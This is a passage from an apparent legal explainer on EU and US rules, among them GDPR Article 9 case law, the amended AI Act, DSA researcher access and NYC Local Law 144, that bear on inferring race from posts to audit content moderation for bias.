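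In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided whether this protection extends to traits that the data only imply. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people, including heads of organisations that received public money, to declare their private interests. The authorities published these declarations online. Because a declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, readers could work out the person's sexual orientation.

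The court ruled that publishing such information is processing special category data, even though nobody had stated their sexual orientation. According to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data*, the test is whether someone could learn the trait through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The case was about names, not classifiers, but a program that deduces race from posts seems to meet this test easily. A researcher therefore can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that the posts never mention race.

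The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July 2026 that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### Bias checks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act specifically permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The permission is in a new Article 4a, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for such processing. The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

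Under the first paragraph of Article 4a, providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies or other bodies that develop them) may process special category data only as far as strictly necessary. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they must meet several conditions at once, including that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test.

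This paragraph of the Act is of little use to most of the audits described so far. Outside researchers who test someone else's system are not its providers, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention hate-speech filters or social media feeds. Even a provider might struggle to show that inferring race from text is necessary, because processing the labels does little to detect bias if they are too inaccurate to measure a gap in recall.

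University researchers may fall outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes an exclusion for AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A race classifier built only for a study could qualify, but the researchers would still have duties under the GDPR.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

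Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data. The research must help identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. An audit of whether a platform removes more posts by one ethnic group could therefore be eligible, but a study of Black and White users in the United States probably would not be.

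X's Developer Agreement repeats this limit and allows researchers with such access to use the data only for that purpose. X's Developer Policy exempts these researchers from its usual limits on sharing data, but the clause on access does not exempt them from the ban on inferring race. The GDPR also applies.

An audit of European users would also need different categories. For example, race classifiers built for the United States have no label for people of Turkish or North African descent.

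### Rules in the United States

Some US insurance regulators accept inferred race. Xin and colleagues cite New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which the state's regulator issued in 2024, and a testing framework that Colorado drafted under a 2021 law against unfair discrimination by insurers. In 2026, they still described Colorado's framework as a draft. They write that several such frameworks contemplate that insurers may infer race by accepted statistical methods if they have no direct data. The methods Xin and colleagues discuss use names and addresses, so these rules are not an endorsement of guessing race from posts.

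New York City takes the opposite approach to automated hiring tools. In its 2023 answers to common questions about Local Law 144, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told auditors not to use inferred or imputed demographic data. Employers can ask applicants about their race and sex, which many lenders aren't allowed to do, so auditors of hiring tools have less need to infer them. The rule keeps wrongly inferred labels out of the comparison between groups, but it also leaves out applicants who don't answer, and the tool may treat them differently from those who do.
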